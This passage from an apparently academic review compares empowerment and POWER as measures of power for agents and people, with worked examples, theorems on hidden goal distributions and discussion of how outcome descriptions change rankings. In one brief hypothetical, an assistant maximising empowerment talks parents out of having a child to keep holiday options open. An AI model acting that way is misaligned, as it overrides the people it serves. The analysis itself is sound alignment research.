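Engineers can measure the noise in a real robot, but in a simulation they often have to choose it. Jung and colleagues explain that in a continuous world without noise, different actions almost always lead to at least slightly different states, so every state gets the maximum score and empowerment can't distinguish between them. They therefore add a small amount of random noise, which they interpret as the limited precision of the agent's actions or sensors. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also includes a noise term, and its description of the classical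 empowerment controller lists the planning horizon among the inputs.

Other agents are a further source of noise. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions as interference, so each agent's score depends on what the others are assumed to do. A person's empowerment in a crowded corridor could be high or low depending on whether other people are assumed to step aside.

### Fixed plans and responsive ones

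The standard definition considers only sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Suppose a panel lights up red or blue at random, and a door opens only if a person then presses the button of the same colour. A person who sees the light first can choose whether the door opens. If they have to pick a button before the light comes on, the door opens half the time whichever button they pick. The standard two-step empowerment is therefore 0 bits if the sensor registers only the door at the end.

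Tiomkin and colleagues developed process empowerment to deal with such cases. They replace fixed sequences with policies, π, that can respond to what the sensor registers along the way, and define

$$\mathfrak{E}^{PR}_n(s) = \max_{\pi}\ I(S_n;\,S_1,\dots,S_{n-1},A_1,\dots,A_n\mid s).$$

For the door, this gives 1 bit. The paper's example is a windy bridge, three squares long, that leads over water from a narrow strip of land to a large open area. The wind sometimes pushes the agent in a random direction, and an agent that falls into the water can do nothing more. With fixed sequences, empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because many of the sequences end in the water, so an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment stays on the narrow strip. With responsive policies, the agent can correct for the wind, and empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. The choice between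 fixed sequences and responsive policies therefore determines whether the middle of the bridge has higher empowerment than the strip.

Process empowerment also counts some things the agent does not control. If someone watches a coin land and cannot affect it, the formula still gives 1 bit, because the face the coin lands on determines the final reading. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of random events as well as actions. They mention a way to separate the two, but keep the combined version because it suits an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

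Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use directed information, which counts only what the actions add at each step to what one could already predict from the earlier states:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

At its maximum, this gives 1 bit for the door and 0 for the coin.

### End states and whole trajectories

Turner and colleagues' appendix also describes two environments that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control. The same is true of two imaginary towns where a newcomer has lunch at one of two cafés and then moves permanently into one of two houses. In the first town, each café leads to a different house. In the second, either café leads to either house. Both towns have two possible locations after any number of steps, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But only the newcomer in the second town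 can always combine their favourite café with their favourite house.

POWER reflects the difference, since under the IID uniform distribution with γ = 0.5 it is about 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues prove that, in their own pair of environments, the one that gives the agent more control has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions.

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the state trajectories that stationary policies produce. A trajectory is the whole series of states, and a stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. This change would answer both of their objections. The first town has two such trajectories, which would give 1 bit, and the second has four, which would give 2 bits. In the lobby, the person must choose the same room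 on every visit, which would give two trajectories and 1 bit at every horizon. They still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because they define it in terms of optimal value.

Process empowerment, which came later, does not settle these cases. It still measures only the final reading, and Tiomkin and colleagues show that it equals standard empowerment in deterministic worlds, such as the lobby and both towns.

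The version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use comes closer to the suggestion because it covers the whole trajectory. In a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so it also gives 1 bit for the first town and 2 for the second. However, it allows policies that depend on what has happened so far, so the person in the lobby can choose a different room on each visit, and empowerment grows from 1 bit at one step to 50 bits at 100 steps. Dividing by the number of steps gives a long-run rate of half a bit per step in the lobby, but a rate of 0 in both Room L and Room R, because a person in either room makes only one choice. Comparing decisions that people can't undo therefore still requires choosing a horizon.

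Counting trajectories also makes timing part of the outcome. Suppose the person in Room L can wait before building, while the person in Room R has to paint immediately but has a fourth shade to choose from. If only the state after three steps counts, the first person can end up with a clinic, a school or neither, which is about 1.58 bits, and the second can end up with a wall in any of four shades, which is 2 bits. If trajectories count, the first person can build either building at any of the three steps or not build at all. That makes seven trajectories, or about 2.81 bits, while the second person still has 2. Room L has higher empowerment only if a clinic built on Monday and the same clinic built on Tuesday count as different outcomes. The difference could matter to a patient who needs treatment on Monday night, but the formula counts the two days separately whether or not anyone needs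 treatment.

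## Whether empowerment contains a hidden distribution over goals

Some researchers present the absence of a reward distribution as one of empowerment's main advantages. *AvE* (2020), a paper on AI assistants, claims that its agents can learn to help people "without any information or prior assumptions about the human's goals or intentions". But a formula that doesn't mention goals can still rank situations exactly as an average over particular goals would, and anyone who used it would then be accepting those goals without having chosen them.

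### When every action works

Suppose there are N possible outcomes, all permanent, and an agent can reach any one of k of them with certainty. Its empowerment is log₂ k, its average success with equally weighted indicator rewards is k/N, and its POWER under the IID uniform distribution is k/(k + 1). All three rise with k, so they rank such situations in the same order. As with the two rooms, every other IID distribution also gives this order, provided the rewards vary at all, but a distribution that treats the outcomes unequally may not. For choices of this kind, empowerment therefore ranks situations as though every outcome were equally likely to be the goal.

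The three formulas put different distances between the situations, which matters when someone has to trade one gain against another. For example, an assistant in a world with ten outcomes might be able to help only one of two people. Its help would increase the number of outcomes the first person can reach from one to two, or the number the second can reach from four to eight.

| Person helped | Gain in empowerment | Gain in average success | Gain in POWER, IID uniform |
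|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1 outcome to 2 | 1 bit | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Second, from 4 outcomes to 8 | 1 bit | 0.4 | 0.089 |

Helping the second person raises average success more, helping the first raises POWER more, and empowerment changes by the same amount either way. An assistant that added up people's scores would behave quite differently depending on which formula it used, even though the formulas always rank people's power in the same order.

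One reward distribution reproduces the spacing of empowerment as well as its order. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest value in a sample. The chance that a draw from its standard form falls below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ), so the chance that k independent draws all fall below x is

$$\exp\left(-k\,e^{-x}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\ln k)}\right).$$

The best of k Gumbel draws follows the original curve moved to the right by ln k, so it averages ln k plus a constant of about 0.577. Since ln k is empowerment in different units, averaging over Gumbel rewards agrees with empowerment on every trade-off between outcomes that an agent can reach with certainty. Turner and colleagues require bounded rewards, and Gumbel rewards are unbounded, but cutting off the tails far enough out changes the averages by an arbitrarily small amount. When outcomes are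 certain, empowerment therefore contains a hidden, symmetric distribution over goals.

### When actions can fail

The match breaks down once actions have uncertain results. The following counterexample is worked out from the definitions rather than taken from a published paper. There are two permanent outcomes, a and b, and three states in which an agent takes a single action:

- In X, one action aims at a and the other at b, and each reaches its target with probability 0.8. Otherwise the other outcome occurs.
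- In Y, one action produces a for certain, and the other produces a or b with equal probability.
- Y′ is the same as Y with a and b exchanged.

X has an empowerment of 0.278 bits, while Y and Y′ each have 0.322. A hidden reward distribution would therefore have to give both Y and Y′ more POWER than X.

Let m be the mean of the two rewards, and let d be the reward for a minus the reward for b. The best action in each state then has an expected reward of

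$$V_X = m + 0.3\,|d|, \qquad V_Y = m + \max\left(\tfrac{d}{2},\,0\right), \qquad V_{Y'} = m + \max\left(-\tfrac{d}{2},\,0\right).$$

Whichever outcome the agent prefers, only one of the last two maxima is above 0, so

$$V_Y + V_{Y'} = 2m + 0.5\,|d| \;\le\; 2m + 0.6\,|d| = 2V_X.$$

This holds for every reward function, so it also holds for the average over any distribution of them. If Y and Y′ each had more POWER than X, their POWER would add up to more than twice that of X, which is impossible. No reward distribution can therefore reproduce the ranking that empowerment gives these three states.

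| Measure | X | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| POWER, IID uniform | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| POWER, indicator rewards, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| POWER, indicator reward for a only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A distribution must favour a to rank Y above X, but it must favour b to rank Y′ above X. The capacity calculation avoids this conflict because it sets its weights separately for each state. At capacity, outcome a occurs half the time in X, four times in five in Y, and one time in five in Y′.

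Empowerment ranks Y first because outcome b in Y reveals with certainty which action the agent took, while no outcome in X does. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, channel capacity is about sending messages over many uses of a channel. A sender with many uses can exploit an occasional unmistakable signal, but someone who chooses once between a clinic and a school cannot.

Giving extra credit for reliability can also rank Y above X. If we cube each goal's chance of success before adding them up, X gets 0.8³ + 0.8³ = 1.02 and Y gets 1 + 0.5³ = 1.13, as does Y′. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power uses an exponent above 1 to favour reliable success. Empowerment contains no such exponent, but anyone who ranks these states by it still accepts a view about how much a guaranteed result is worth compared with two probable ones. People can disagree about this judgement of risk even if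 they give every goal the same weight.

Disagreements of this kind are fairly common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments, each with 50 states. Every state had eight actions and five outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities linking actions to outcomes. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that, in this setup, increases with a person's average chance of reaching a goal, counting each outcome equally as a goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, which means that the two rankings disagreed on about 21 per cent of pairs of states. They caution that the simulation makes agreement more likely, because every outcome in it is something a person might want.

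### An adversary in place of a prior

Empowerment has another connection with goals, which involves the worst case rather than an average. It starts from an old theorem by Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko about channel capacity:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \min_{q}\,\max_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q\big).$$

Here q is a forecast of the outcome, made without knowing which action the agent will take. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, measures in bits how badly the forecast fits the results of an action. The forecaster chooses q to minimize the largest divergence across the actions, and an adversary then picks the action that the forecast fits worst. In state Y, the best forecast assigns probability 4/5 to outcome a and 1/5 to outcome b. Both actions then have a divergence of 0.322 bits, which equals the state's empowerment.

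*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) turns this into a theorem about reward functions. It studies agents that practise in an environment before they receive a task. Such an agent learns a set of skills, which are policies that lead to distinguishable states. The input to the channel is a skill z rather than a sequence of n actions, and the output is a state s, sampled in proportion to the discounted time the agent spends in it. The theorem therefore applies to a close variant of n-step empowerment rather than the original measure.

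Let ρ be the share of time that an agent's initial behaviour spends in each state. The adversary looks at ρ and chooses any reward function r. The agent then changes its behaviour to ρ*, at a total cost of

$$\text{Cost}(\rho,r) = \min_{\rho^*}\left[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\right].$$

The first two terms are the agent's regret, the reward it misses by not behaving in the best possible way, ρ⁺. The last term charges it for moving away from its initial behaviour. Theorem 4.1 says that the lowest worst-case cost equals the largest mutual information between skills and states:

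$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\text{Cost}(\rho,r) = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z).$$

The best initial behaviour is to pick a skill at random, using the probabilities that maximise the mutual information. Nobody has to specify which reward functions are likely, because the adversary chooses the reward function after seeing how the agent has prepared.

The proof also shows that the adversary picks the reward function log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), up to a constant. This reward is high for states that the best behaviour visits often and the initial behaviour visits rarely. The agent adapts to it completely, so its regret is 0 and its total loss is the KL penalty. In a room where the agent can reach each of k outcomes with certainty, the best preparation is to spread the probability evenly over them, and the KL penalty for switching to any single outcome is then log k.

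This is a weaker defence of empowerment as a measure of power than it may sound. The quantity on the left of the theorem is a cost, so a state with more empowerment has a higher worst-case cost. A prisoner with only one possible future never has to adapt, so their cost is 0. Regret doesn't measure the prisoner's lack of options either, since it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. The theorem describes a good way to prepare within a given environment, but it does not imply that an agent with higher empowerment will achieve more.

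The equality with mutual information also depends on letting the adversary choose rewards of any size. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, the agent can ignore the new task and lose at most 1. Working through the formula for a room with k certain outcomes gives a worst-case cost of

$$1-\ln\left(1+\frac{e-1}{k}\right),$$

which is 0.38 for two outcomes, 0.64 for four and 0.81 for eight. With unlimited rewards, the corresponding costs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The rooms stay in the same order, but the spacing changes again, so limiting how much anyone can care about an outcome would alter the trade-offs. An adversary needs no probabilities, but someone still has to decide which reward functions it may choose from.

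Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model of adaptation as idealised. The agent moves directly from one distribution over states to another, without collecting data or working out which actions would produce the change. They also show that the skills omit many optimal policies. Under a mild condition, maximising mutual information gives weight to no more distinct skills than there are states. Each skill is optimal for some reward function, but an environment with ten states and two actions can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that are optimal for some reward function, and at most ten of them would be skills. An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore do worse than it could on many tasks.

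*Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) explicitly uses a uniform distribution over goals. In its simplest case, an agent in a world without randomness gets a reward only if it finishes an episode in one particular state, and it doesn't know which. It tries different states until it finds the right one, then returns there in every later episode. If each exploratory episode ends in the goal state with probability q, the search takes 1/q episodes on average.

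If the agent knows how likely each state is to be the goal, it should explore in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities. Suppose the goal is the clinic with probability 0.9 and the school with probability 0.1. The agent should then try the clinic three quarters of the time and the school one quarter. It will reach the goal in 1.6 episodes on average, compared with 2 if it tries both equally often. If the goal turns out to be the school, however, the first strategy averages 4 episodes, while trying both equally often still averages 2.

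When the goal distribution is unknown, Gupta and colleagues judge the agent by its worst-case regret. They show that exploring all final states equally often minimises this regret (Lemma 1). They also show that maximising the mutual information between the final state and a code that tells the agent what to do produces this uniform distribution, provided some scheme can assign each code a single final state and cover all the states evenly (Lemma 2). The result is the same as drawing indicator rewards with equal weights. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that the goal was one particular state would have good reason to explore differently, so the uniform distribution suits people who know nothing about the goal or are unusually worried about being wrong.

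Lemma 3 gives the same result for tasks that reward a complete trajectory, but a uniform distribution over trajectories differs from one over final states. The person in Room L who could wait before building had seven possible trajectories. Three ended with a clinic, three with a school and one with neither. A uniform distribution over final states assigns probability 1/3 to each of these endings, while a uniform distribution over trajectories assigns 3/7 to each building and 1/7 to building nothing. The worst-case argument does not determine which distribution to use.

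The lemmas cover only environments without randomness and learners that remember nothing until they find the goal. Gupta and colleagues also tested the approach on simulated robots, which had to reach particular positions or run at particular speeds. Robots that had practised on tasks generated from mutual information learned faster than robots starting from scratch. In two of the three environments, they eventually did about as well as robots that had practised on hand-designed tasks. In the third, which used a four-legged robot, the hand-designed tasks worked better. Even tasks from a randomly initialised neural network helped in some cases, which suggests that much of the benefit came from becoming familiar with the environment, whatever the practice goals were.

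### Guarantees about average reward

A person deciding whether to trust an assistant that maximises empowerment will probably want to know how well it helps with typical goals, which requires a distribution. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves what it describes as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It replaces channel capacity with effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how the person actually behaves. If 𝓔 is the discounted total of this mutual information and J is the person's average reward, the theorem states that

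$$\sqrt{\mathcal E}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

The parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. More effective empowerment raises the lower bound on J, but J itself may not rise.

J averages over rewards that, after shifting and rescaling, are non-negative and add up to 1 across all states, with every such combination equally likely. Like the IID uniform distribution, this distribution treats every state alike, but its rewards are not independent, because a high reward in one state leaves less for the others. The theorem also assumes that the horizon is sufficiently long and that the person can eventually reach every state. The second condition excludes the two rooms, because a person in Room L can never end up with a red wall.

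The distribution of goals also affects effective empowerment, even though using this measure may spare an assistant from having to infer anyone's goals. Because the person can eventually reach every state, the direct effect of one action on the distant future fades as the horizon grows. The proof therefore links the action to the distant future through the person's reward function, which influences both what they do now and where they spend their time later. If everyone had the same known goal, that link would carry no information.

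The method did well in tests with simulated people. In one cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 5 for *AvE*. An assistant could help with the tasks by staying out of the way or responding to what its partner did. These results show that effective empowerment can be useful for some ordinary goals, but they do not test the assumption that all states are equally valuable on average.

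*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for channel capacity, again using skills and discounted time in each state. The paper partly answers Salge and colleagues' conjecture that empowerment would help agents with a wide range of goals. In one of its gridworlds, an agent that seeks high empowerment picks up a key and carries it to the middle of the area that the key opens, without being told what the key is for. From there it can quickly reach many places.

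Theorem 4.3 assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread for every state. The agent learns the rewards and then uses whichever of its skills earns the most. Its average reward is then at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between its skills and the states it reaches. This bound is rather loose. If there are only two states and the agent can reach either with certainty, the bound is about 0.34, while the actual average is 0.80. With eight such states, the bound is 1.03 and the actual average is 4.03. In the paper's experiments, the bound also became looser as the number of skills grew, and tighter as the agent gained more control over where it ended up.

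A lower bound also does not determine which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues compare two states. In the first, the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes. In the second, it can aim at three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first state has higher empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward under their symmetric distribution. The comparison of X, Y and Y′ rules out every reward distribution, but this example may be more worrying for anyone who hoped to use empowerment as a substitute for average reward, because the two measures rank the states differently under the same distribution for which the theorem holds.

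The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution treats states unequally. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can then have arbitrarily high empowerment even though adapting its behaviour to the reward gains the agent almost nothing. For example, a room with 1,024 shades of red paint has 10 bits of empowerment, but choosing a shade never improves people's reward if they care only about clinics and schools. The guarantee also does not extend to continuous worlds with smooth rewards. A person who can put a chair in any of a thousand distinguishable positions within a centimetre has a lot of empowerment, but any reward that changes gradually with position will be nearly the same for all of them.

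*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* illustrates unequal goals with the example of parents whose choice to have a child leaves them far fewer options for where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to talk them out of having the child for that reason. Under a distribution that treats all states alike, though, each lost destination counts as a lost goal, and enough of them can outweigh the child the parents wanted. According to the paper's appendix, the argument can be extended to other reward distributions by adding a correction that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want. Working out that correction would require the information about people's goals that the method was meant to do without.

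## How the description of outcomes affects both measures

POWER and empowerment both depend on how finely outcomes are divided into states. For example, lost holiday destinations can outweigh the parents' child only if each destination counts as a separate state. An assistant whose model had a single state for "a holiday somewhere" would reach a different answer about the same family.

### Merging the shades

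Suppose someone decides that crimson, scarlet and ruby are all just "a red wall". The three actions in Room R then lead to the same state. Under the IID uniform distribution, the room's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 0. Room L keeps its 2/3 and its 1 bit, so both measures now prefer it. (The figures for the two rooms, here and below, are original calculations from the definitions, not published results.)

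Descriptions can also become more detailed. Perhaps the person in Room L could always choose a blue or green front door for the building, but the original list of outcomes left this out.

| Description of the outcomes | POWER of L | POWER of R | Empowerment of L | Empowerment of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings, three shades | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Shades merged | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
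| Shades merged, buildings merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Door colours included | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

POWER also offers a way to treat the shades as similar without merging them. The distributions that Turner and colleagues allow include ones where the rewards of different states go together. Suppose that with probability q all three shades share a single uniform draw, and otherwise each shade gets its own. The best shade is worth 1/2 on average in the first case and 3/4 in the second, so

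$$\text{POWER}(R) = \frac{q}{2} + \frac{3(1-q)}{4} = \frac34 - \frac q4.$$

Room R's score falls below Room L's 2/3 once q exceeds 1/3. Anyone who thinks the exact shade would be irrelevant more than a third of the time should therefore rank Room L first. Each state's reward is uniform from 0 to 1 whatever q is, so checking the states one at a time would not reveal a change in q.

The buildings might also share a reward draw, since someone who wants to help a town could be equally happy with a clinic or a school. If they share a draw with probability r, Room L's POWER is 2/3 − r/6. Room L then has the higher POWER only if q, the probability that the shades share a draw, is greater than (1 + 2r)/3. At r = 1/2, q has to be greater than 2/3.

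Permuting the states discards this information about similarity. When q = 1, the three shades always share a draw. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five outcomes share a draw. Room R has more POWER in three of them, Room L has more in one, and the rooms tie in six. Room R still wins the vote because the case where a clinic, a school and a ruby wall are interchangeable counts as much as the case where the three shades are.

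Empowerment has no equivalent of q. It depends on whether someone can tell crimson from ruby, not on whether they care about the difference. A designer who wants a lower score for Room R has to merge the outcomes, choose a sensor that does not register shade, or add noise. If the sensor reports the wrong shade slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, with both wrong shades equally likely, Room R's empowerment drops to 1 bit, the same as Room L's. This gives the desired score, but it models the person as unable to see a difference that they merely don't care about. That could cause problems elsewhere in the same model, for example if a warning light changes from crimson to ruby.

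### What equal probabilities depend on

Turner and colleagues call the IID uniform distribution on rewards from 0 to 1 "the maximum-entropy distribution", which makes it sound like the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes maximum entropy as a generalisation of the principle of indifference. According to this principle, which John Maynard Keynes named, alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to favour any of them. The entropy of a list of probabilities,

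$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

is highest when they are all equal.

But someone must list the outcomes before maximum entropy can assign them probabilities. With indicator rewards and five outcomes, each outcome gets 1/5, and Room R scores 3/5. Merging the shades leaves three outcomes with 1/3 each, and Room R scores 1/3. In a 1973 work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terrence Fine objected that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different answers for each.

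Dividing the probability in stages is a possible compromise. Rudolf Carnap did this in his work on inductive logic, where each description states which individuals have a property. He grouped the descriptions that differ only in the individuals' names, gave each group the same weight, and divided that weight equally within the group. With three individuals, "all of them have the property" gets 1/4, whereas dividing equally among all eight descriptions would give it 1/8. A similar scheme for the rooms could give the clinic, the school and the red wall 1/3 each, then split the wall's share so that each shade gets 1/9. Room L would lead by 2/3 to 1/3, and all five outcomes would stay on the list. But someone would have to decide to group the shades and not the buildings.

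People who agree on the list can still disagree about how to spread probability over a continuous quantity. The encyclopedia gives an example adapted from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2. Such a cube has a face area below a quarter of a square foot, so the chance is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely. It is 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely.

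The choice of description can reverse a ranking by POWER. Imagine that every outcome gives the agent a cubical water tank and that the reward is the tank's volume. If volumes are uniform from 0 to 1, Room L has a POWER of 0.667, and the coin toss between a room with one exit and a room with four has 0.65. If side lengths are uniform from 0 to 1 instead, a room with k exits has a POWER of k/(k + 3), so Room L has 0.40 and the coin toss has about 0.41. Both distributions treat every outcome alike and keep rewards between 0 and 1. Each also has maximum entropy for its own quantity, volume or side length.

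### Bertrand's paradox and the replies to it

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed the best-known puzzle of this kind in the 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then pick a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes through Bertrand's three answers:

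- Pick one end of the chord on the circle and then a direction, with all angles equally likely. The chord is long enough for a third of the angles, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it. The chord is long enough if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint, with equal areas inside the circle equally likely. The midpoint has to land in a central disc with a quarter of the total area, so the answer is 1/4.

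The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied that the problem has a unique solution. Since the question does not mention the circle's orientation, size or position, he argued, the answer should not depend on them. If the density of midpoints at distance x from the centre is the same in every direction and at every scale, it must be proportional to x to the power c − 2 for some constant c. In a circle of radius ρ, the chance of a long chord is then

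$$\frac{\int_0^{\rho/2} x^{c-2}\,x\,dx}{\int_0^{\rho} x^{c-2}\,x\,dx} = \left(\frac12\right)^c.$$

Jaynes used independence from the circle's position to show that c = 1, which gives 1/2. He also threw straws at a circle on the floor and got results that fit this answer.

Drory argues that Jaynes's choice to picture straws already determined his answer. Moving the circle under a fallen straw changes the chord's midpoint but not the line the straw lies on. If the experimenter instead throws a dart to pick the midpoint and then draws the chord around it, moving the circle changes the chord but not the midpoint. For the distribution to be independent of the circle's position, the density of midpoints must then be constant over the area, so c = 2 and the answer is 1/4. If the experimenter spins a needle to choose an endpoint and then a direction, requiring independence from rotation, scale and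 position gives 1/3.

Drory also ran an experiment. He stood a thin pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords, about 34 per cent, were longer than the triangle's side. This is close to the predicted 1/3. The results of Jaynes's experiment with straws and Drory's with a stick each matched the calculation for the procedure used, so neither experiment can show which procedure "at random" refers to.

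*The Principles of Probability* (2025) interprets the principle of indifference as requiring only that rotating the circle makes no difference. Its Theorem 7.6.3 states that every answer from 0 to 1 is then consistent with the principle. Indifference can rule out some distributions but may still leave many. Similarly, requiring POWER to treat all states alike allows every IID distribution, including both ways of choosing the water tanks.

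According to Drory, the most common reply to Bertrand's paradox is that the question conflates several problems because "random" is imprecise. Once someone specifies how to select the chord, the principle of indifference gives a definite answer. As with forecasts, this reply works better for predicting an unfinished system's goals than for measuring a person's power, because no random process selects the goals that the person could have had.

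The encyclopedia also mentions critics who would express complete ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, Room R's POWER could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. That range includes Room L's 2/3, so POWER would not rank the rooms. This accurately reflects the ignorance, but a measure that often cannot rank situations is not much use for noticing that someone is losing power.

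### Descriptions that might be free of values

Turner considered this problem in the blog post *MDPs are not subjective*, after several people told him that his results depend on subjective modelling decisions. One of their examples was a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's text, different histories never lead to the same state, and every state has equal POWER under an IID distribution. Empowerment has the same problem if the sensor registers the blog, because a student who always has four possible actions then has 2 bits of empowerment per step, whatever else is going on.

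Turner answers that the agent's construction and the dynamics of its task determine the MDP. A programmer decides how the agent encodes its observations and what actions it can send, and the rest follows from how the world responds. The statement that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost is five googolplex different states is a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

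This is a good answer for predicting the behaviour of a particular artificial agent. But it leaves the programmer free to choose the encoding, and it doesn't apply to people, because no programmer has defined a list of states for them. Someone measuring human power needs another way to decide what counts as an outcome, and at least four seem reasonably impartial.

One could count every physical microstate, meaning every arrangement of particles, as a separate outcome. Suppose each building or shade leads at random to one of a million equally likely microstates, each with its own independent uniform reward. The average of a million draws is almost always very close to 1/2, so Room L has a POWER of about 0.50016 and Room R about 0.50024. Empowerment stays at 1 bit for Room L and 1.58 bits for Room R, because the random details carry no information about what the person did. If the person's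 movements also leave traces, and a million different sequences of movement end in different microstates in each room, both rooms have a POWER of about 0.999999 and an empowerment of about 20 bits. The two rooms have nearly the same POWER in both cases.

Physics also doesn't determine how to count microstates as options. Shah and colleagues allow for a sensor that registers the complete state, but the strength of the noise they add still determines how small a difference counts. Even for particles, the right way to count is an empirical matter. If two particles can each be in either of two states, distinguishable particles have four equally likely arrangements and share a state half the time. Photons have only three equally likely arrangements, so they share a state two-thirds of the time. According to the encyclopedia, nobody could have worked out in advance which rule applies to which particles.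 Experiments settled that question for photons, but choosing microstates also requires the judgement that every physical difference matters equally, and no experiment could show that moving an air molecule matters as much as building a clinic.

A neural network could learn which situations to distinguish, and two outcomes would then count as different options if the network encoded them differently. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, called finding the right state representation "an art performed by human designers". Networks such as the SafeLife encoder have since automated some of this work, but designers still choose the training data, the training objective and how much the network can store.

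Suppose a network is trained to reconstruct pictures of the outcomes, and its error is the sum of the squared differences between pixels. A change of shade might alter 5,000 pixels by 0.1 each, so ignoring it would add 50 to the error. Changing the sign on a building from "clinic" to "school" might alter 40 pixels by 1 each, so ignoring that would add only 40. A network that could keep only one of these distinctions would keep the shades and treat the clinic and the school as the same. A network trained to predict where sick people go would probably do the opposite. Choosing a training objective therefore involves a judgement about which distinctions matter, because the objective determines how heavily each mistake is penalized.

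*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) formalises an idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it appears to a particular animal. The paper defines one collection of events from an outside observer's viewpoint and, within it, a smaller collection from the agent's viewpoint. For someone who cannot tell shades of red apart, the smaller collection would include "the wall is red" but not "the wall is ruby".

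This depends on facts about the person's senses, but those facts don't always sort outcomes into separate groups. A person may be unable to tell crimson from scarlet, or scarlet from ruby, but still be able to tell crimson from ruby. Merging every pair they confuse would leave only one outcome, even though they can tell two of the three apart. Someone also has to decide whether the person may use instruments and how long they have to look. Most importantly, the approach assumes that differences people can't perceive don't matter to their power. Water with lead in it can look and taste like clean water, but most people would want to count the ability to choose between them as part of a person's power.

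One could give simpler goals more weight by halving a goal's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. Each outcome's weight then depends on the description language. In a language for town planners, the clinic and the school might take 2 bits each and the shades 3 bits each. With indicator rewards, Room L would have a POWER of 4/7 and Room R would have 3/7. In a language for painters, the shades might take 2 bits each and the buildings 3 bits each, so Room L would have a POWER of 1/4 and Room R would have 3/4.

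By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of anything in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on what is described. The choice of language is therefore unimportant for very long descriptions. But the constant can be large, and in the two rooms a difference of one bit per outcome was enough to reverse the ranking. Languages also tend to have short words for what their speakers mention often, so adopting a language means adopting some of its speakers' views about which distinctions are worth making.

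## Measures of human power with a declared set of goals

One response to these problems is to list the goals that count, so that anyone can inspect them and object. Heitzig and Potham do this in their measures of human power. They treat a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which a town has a clinic, and give each person h a family of possible goals, 𝒢ₕ. They designed the measures for an AI system that tries to protect people's power without knowing what anyone currently wants.

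### From single goals to individual power

The 2026 paper begins with a score for each goal, called goal-attainment capability:

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and not in } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

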